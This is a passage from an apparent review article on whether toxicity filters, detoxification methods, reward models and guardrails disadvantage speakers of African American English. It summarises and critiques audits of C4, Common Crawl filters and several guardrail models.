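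Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2020) had tried to remove dialect from the classifier's internal representation. They trained a second network to guess the dialect from that representation, and trained the classifier to make the guesses fail. On the dataset that Zhou's team later used, the false positive rate for offensive language in AAE fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. On the smaller dataset that Davidson and Weber had helped build, it rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, so the rate is based on only 49 non-toxic tweets. When almost every AAE example is labelled toxic, a classifier also has very little data from which to learn the difference between dialect and abuse.

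Correcting 954 labels had a larger effect than any change to the training method, which supports the view that labels matter. But Zhou and colleagues did not use the corrected classifier to detoxify a language model, so their experiment does not directly test Xu's explanation.

Using a newer language model to correct the labels could bring the bias back. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated AAE speakers as more toxic than speakers of standard English. Translating the tweets first, as Zhou's team did, at least keeps the dialect out of the text that the model rates.

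### Newer detoxification methods

Some researchers later claimed that their methods reduce toxicity without harming minorities. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) introduced UDDIA, which adjusts a small share of GPT-2's parameters while the model generates text. PPLM's classifier provides the toxicity signal, and a second signal reduces the model's tendency to favour words tied to one group. If a finished continuation's perplexity is too high, UDDIA regenerates it with a lighter adjustment.

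UDDIA was tested on 175 prompts that mention a man or a woman, each paired with a copy that swaps the gender. The perplexity of the continuations differed between the genders by 5.5 points for plain GPT-2, 10.5 for PPLM and 3.1 for UDDIA. On the AAE tweets that Groenwold and colleagues had collected, UDDIA lowered the perplexity of the continuations from 60 to 47.

These figures describe text the models generated, whereas Xu's perplexities describe tweets people wrote. A model that replies to AAE in standard English would do well on UDDIA's measure, so the lower figure does not show that the model handles AAE better. When Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on existing Wikipedia text, it rose from 23 to 1,580, although UDDIA's rewriting step cannot operate in that test. Toxic continuations also still followed 23.9% of AAE prompts, compared with 10.2% of their standard English versions.

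SASA, the method in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024), also reduced a difference in toxicity between groups. Before detoxification, a Llama model's toxic rate was 6.6% for text about actresses and 3.1% for text about actors, and SASA brought the two into balance. This result is useful, but it doesn't show how well the model can write about either group.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues against filtering the training data at all. Its experiments mixed text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, into C4. Models that saw more 4chan text were more toxic at first but less toxic after steering. The proposed explanation is that developers can steer a model away from toxicity only if the model represents toxicity well. Keeping all the data would also keep the AAE that a filter removes by mistake. However, steering still needs a definition of toxicity,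 and a biased definition could cause the same harm.

Most recent work on AAE tested finished models without isolating the effect of detoxification. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred standard English continuations even after AAE text. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the preference most strongly. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that AAE is already at a disadvantage in base models, which have had no safety training. An AAE text and its standard English version pushed a model's parameters in directions that differed more than those for two unrelated standard English texts. Detoxification therefore cannot be the only source of the disadvantage in current models.

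*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) suggests, by contrast, that safeguards may restrain a model from changing its style in response to dialect. It compared Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards. The uncensored version answered AAE prompts in simpler language, with readability scores 11% higher. The comparison covers only one small model and its answers to AAE prompts, so the difference could also reflect a general shift to simpler writing.

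### Reward models

Developers now use human preferences for much of their safety training. People choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write replies that score well. If these people misjudge AAE, the reward model can pass their mistakes on to the language model, much as a toxicity classifier does.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Maarten Sap, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. The researchers translated the prompts and replies into AAE using grammar and spelling rules, then checked whether the models still picked the better reply. All 17 were less accurate on the AAE versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?",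 one model correctly preferred a refusal, but it chose the reply "1234" when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave higher scores to WAE replies than to their AAE translations, even when the prompt was in AAE. The gap was about as large after AAE prompts (0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations) as after WAE prompts (0.39 to 0.96). Training a language model on these scores would push it to answer AAE speakers in WAE.

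The translations may exaggerate the effect. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated text produced by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping its meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so a reward model might score it lower for sounding unnatural. On 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them Groenwold's tweets, only six models scored the WAE versions significantly higher, while nine scored the AAE versions higher and two showed no significant difference. This test is also limited, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt and reward models normally score replies to a question.

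Yang also found that reward models did not penalise AAE uniformly. They gave higher scores to single words found only in AAE than to words found only in standard English, but in full reasoning problems they penalised AAE by an amount that varied with the task and the model. The loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured is therefore better established than a general tendency to score AAE lower. Mire and colleagues did not train a language model on the scores, and their reward models scored helpfulness as well as safety, so the study shows how preference training could disadvantage AAE speakers but does not test detoxification.

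## What filters and guardrails remove, and the choice developers face

C4's makers had already dropped every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words before Welbl and colleagues filtered the dataset with Perspective. The list was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Auditors don't need to train a model to examine the text that a filter deletes, so they can see from the start whose writing it removes.

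### What the C4 word list deleted

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without its word-list filter. The list includes "sex", "porn", a slur against gay men and the reclaimed form of the N-word. The researchers grouped 100,000 of the documents deleted by the filter into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

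The list was more likely to remove documents that mention a sexual orientation than those that mention a race or ethnic group. In a hand check of 50 deleted documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including some about same-sex marriage. The rest were the kind the list was meant to catch.

Dodge and colleagues used the dialect detector of Blodgett, Green and O'Connor to measure the list's effect by dialect. The list removed 42% of the documents that the detector classed as AAE, compared with 32% for Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% for WAE. Using the same detector, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found 447,032 AAE documents without the list and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37%, compared with about 8% for C4 as a whole.

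But they also had three native AAE speakers read about a thousand of the texts the detector had picked out, and the readers found AAE features in fewer than half. The detector was less accurate at higher confidence scores. The readers confirmed 45% of the texts scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 23% of those scored above 0.9. Many of the texts without AAE features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. If most "AAE documents" contain no AAE, the true removal rate for AAE could be well above or below 42%.

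A second tool, which detects grammatical features instead of vocabulary, gives better evidence that the list removes AAE. Every AAE feature it detects was less frequent in the filtered texts. The dropped copula, as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and became much rarer.

Dropping the word list would still add little AAE to the training data. Deas and colleagues calculate that it would raise the share of C4 documents classed as AAE from about 0.08% to 0.11%. They suspect the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because everyday AAE conversation rarely appears on the web pages developers collect.

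### Classifiers and quality filters

Most developers no longer rely on simple word lists, so Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters that use a trained model. Some detect the language or toxicity of a text, and others estimate its "quality", often by comparing it with a source such as Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to keep WAE than AAE. However, the test counted a text as AAE if the detector scored it at 0.8 or more, and in C4 the readers had confirmed only 23% to 31% of such texts as AAE. The filters may have been reacting to texts that the detector mislabeled, such as lists of rappers.

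Another test used AAE from recorded conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations, which suggests that the vocabulary of lyrics and social media triggers the filters more than AAE grammar does. There were no WAE conversations for comparison, so the test can't show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied the people named in a text rather than its dialect. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked up each named person's gender and origin in Wikidata, an online database. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

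| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, scores of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
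| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The C4 list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men. Much of this gap probably comes from pornography, since the occupation that the toxicity filters removed most often among Western women was "pornographic actor". A developer might accept losing those mentions, but the Hatebase list is harder to defend. It is meant to catch racist and misogynist language, yet its most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

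Quality filters removed far more text, and more mentions of men than of women, but they were poor at removing harmful text. The filter based on Reddit links deleted 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, so it was more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an unflagged one.

These figures cover only people with a Wikidata entry, two thirds of whom were Western men. They provide little evidence about private individuals or about words such as "gay" and "Muslim", which Xu and colleagues tested.

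### Guardrails

A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts or replies for harm while a language model is in use. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guardrails and four training-data filters on sentences from Common Crawl. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from a safety benchmark.

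Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The figures were 48.1% and 33.0% for MD-Judge, 68.3% and 43.6% for Qwen3Guard, and 76.8% and 48.5% for the C4 word list. The other three filters flagged transgender mentions no more often than cisgender ones, and Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary mentions slightly less often than mentions of men. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups.

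The percentages also look alarming because they are calculated only from sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about one group, 50 of them through the word list, and 10 of 1,000 about another group, 8 of them through the word list. By the audit's method, the word list's rates would be 50% and 80%, although it flagged 5% of the first group's sentences and 0.8% of the second's.

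This selection also affects the guardrail results. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well with the C4 word list, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). If the flagged sentences about transgender people contain more sexual words, guardrails that react to such words will flag more of them. The audit doesn't show how often a guardrail would block an ordinary sentence about a transgender person.

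Mentions of Central America had the highest rates, at 99.3% for the word list and 95.9% and 98.7% for two of the guardrails. A batch of near-identical explicit pages could have produced rates this close to 100%, but Stranisci and colleagues don't explain them.

They also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier had marked as toxic explained how doctors scrape the skin to examine a wart. But the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably raised both percentages. The students' task also differed from a guardrail's, because an escort advertisement may be acceptable as training data even if a developer doesn't want a chatbot to write one.

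Even for training data, there was no simple human standard to compare the systems with. When the students reviewed text about sex work, they wanted to remove some advertisements because those ads treat women as commodities, but keep others because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

### What AAE speakers experience and want

Xu and colleagues predicted several harms from detoxification. AAE speakers might have to code-switch to WAE for a system to work properly, and some might stop using it. A model that writes only WAE could also reinforce the belief that AAE is bad English. A model that avoids naming minorities could add to the stigma they face. For example, Microsoft's Zo chatbot would discuss Christianity but not Islam. Xu and colleagues based these predictions on their results and earlier research, and did not study users.

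Code-switching has the most support. "It's Kind of Like Code-Switching" (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) studied Black older adults who used a voice assistant for health information. Black users also suspect that developers overlook AAE speakers, according to a 2024 study by Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues that Deas and colleagues cite. Neither study isolates the effect of detoxification, however. A voice assistant trained on too little AAE would force its users to adapt even without any toxicity filtering.

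The prediction about AAE in a model's replies is less secure, because many AAE speakers don't want a chatbot to write it. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite a chatbot's lines in 100 scripted conversations to include a low, medium or high amount of AAE. Twelve AAE-speaking students rated standard English best on every measure, and their scores fell as the amount of AAE rose. Standard English had a particularly clear lead on trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role.

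The students may have been rejecting a poor imitation. At the high setting the models relied on phonetic spellings, and raters said most of the models sounded like a young man, although the instructions described a middle-aged woman. In a spoken version with eight raters, the best chatbot combined an African American voice with standard English wording. People may also expect standard English from software because software has always used it.

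*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) found that Black Americans favoured mainstream English for formal tasks but were open to AAE in casual conversation. They wanted to decide for themselves when a model would switch.

These preferences concern how a model writes, and a model can understand AAE without replying in it. Finch and colleagues rewrote only the chatbot's lines and left the imagined user's in standard English, so their test did not measure comprehension of AAE. Someone who prefers replies in WAE is still poorly served if the model misinterprets their question, as one reward model did with the AAE question about a partner's PIN.

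Generating AAE matters more when the text is meant to be the user's own, as in autocomplete or a drafted message. A tool that offers only WAE pushes AAE writers away from their dialect, while one that imitates AAE badly may caricature it. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham et al., 2024) describes this tension in writing tools used by Black Americans. Deleting AAE from the training data could harm a model's ability to understand the dialect as well as generate it, so the preferences about chatbots are a weak argument for deleting it.

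### Erasure or exposure

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to build training sets. They argue that deleting text by and about minorities makes models work worse for those groups and denies them the benefits of tools such as search and translation. They did not train a model to test this, but the DeepMind researchers later found the same pattern when they filtered text with Perspective.

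But unfiltered web text contains a lot of abuse. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl even after filtering. Also, not all text that resembles AAE comes from AAE speakers. Readers in the *Data Caricatures* study thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies using the dialect in advertising.

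The same readers judged that 24.5% of the AAE texts left in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to generate. Both shares were higher without the word list, so the list had removed some material that AAE speakers might object to. These percentages are unreliable, though, because the readers agreed no better than chance about stereotypes (a kappa of −0.021) and only slightly better about appropriateness (0.188).

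A developer who makes a system less sensitive so that it stops flagging AAE may also let through more of the abuse aimed at AAE speakers. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that false alarms and missed abuse both happen because systems judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does.

They tested five open systems in eleven languages. The harmless test sentences were deliberately confusing, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it, and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearwords. The table shows results for four of the systems in two of the languages.

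| System | Harmless English flagged | English hate missed | Harmless Arabic flagged | Arabic hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

The keyword list raised the fewest false alarms in Arabic but gave Arabic speakers no protection, so a filter can't be judged by false alarms alone. In English, PolyGuard missed almost no hate, less than the larger Qwen3Guard, but flagged more than twice as many harmless sentences. A better system can still reduce false alarms without missing more hate. The larger Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds in English than the smaller one, although it missed more hate in Arabic.

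The study did not test AAE as a dialect. Some of the English sentences do contain reclaimed slurs, and the smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of those sentences. All three authors have a commercial interest in the argument. Sabadin runs Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, Harding co-founded it, and Kingston advises it. They did not test any Tuteliq product.

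The argument about exposure applies mainly to guardrails and moderation, where a missed insult reaches a person immediately. If an abusive page gets past a training-data filter, developers can still deal with it later, but a guardrail can't restore knowledge of AAE that a model never learned. This favours lighter filtering of training data and more work at later stages. In the DeepMind study, the output filter also reduced toxicity more than the strictest training-data filter. But output filters can hide whole groups from view, and reward models score AAE inaccurately, so moving the work to later stages doesn't remove the bias.

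### What developers do

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets published up to 2024. Meta roughly followed the approach of filtering less and correcting later with Llama 3. According to the review, Meta identified toxic text in the training data without removing it and used that information at a later safety stage. Keeping such text may also help models recognise toxicity, since the review cites research by Longpre and colleagues in which removing it made models worse at doing so.

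The makers of Dolma, an open dataset, chose to filter it, but they tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. The review treats this as a rare exception. The test is useful but covers only the groups included in it. In the audit of named people, the same classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men.

Many other developers disclosed little. Google's report on its Gemma model covered filtering in one short paragraph, and its Gemini report referred to safety filtering under the company's own policies. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering training data for harm in the reports on Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that developers had lost interest in careful data filtering as they turned to safety measures applied after training. Without the filter or the deleted text, outsiders can't repeat Dodge and colleagues'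 C4 comparison for these models.

Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often each filter flags text about different groups, but small tests could make those figures misleading. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a system with a 10% error rate in each of ten languages or dialects will still show a gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and the worst when tested on 100 cases in each. Detecting a dialect with an error rate 10 points above the others takes about 200 cases per dialect, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. For AAE, those cases should come from people who speak it, because the detector that most audits rely on is wrong about web text more than half the time.
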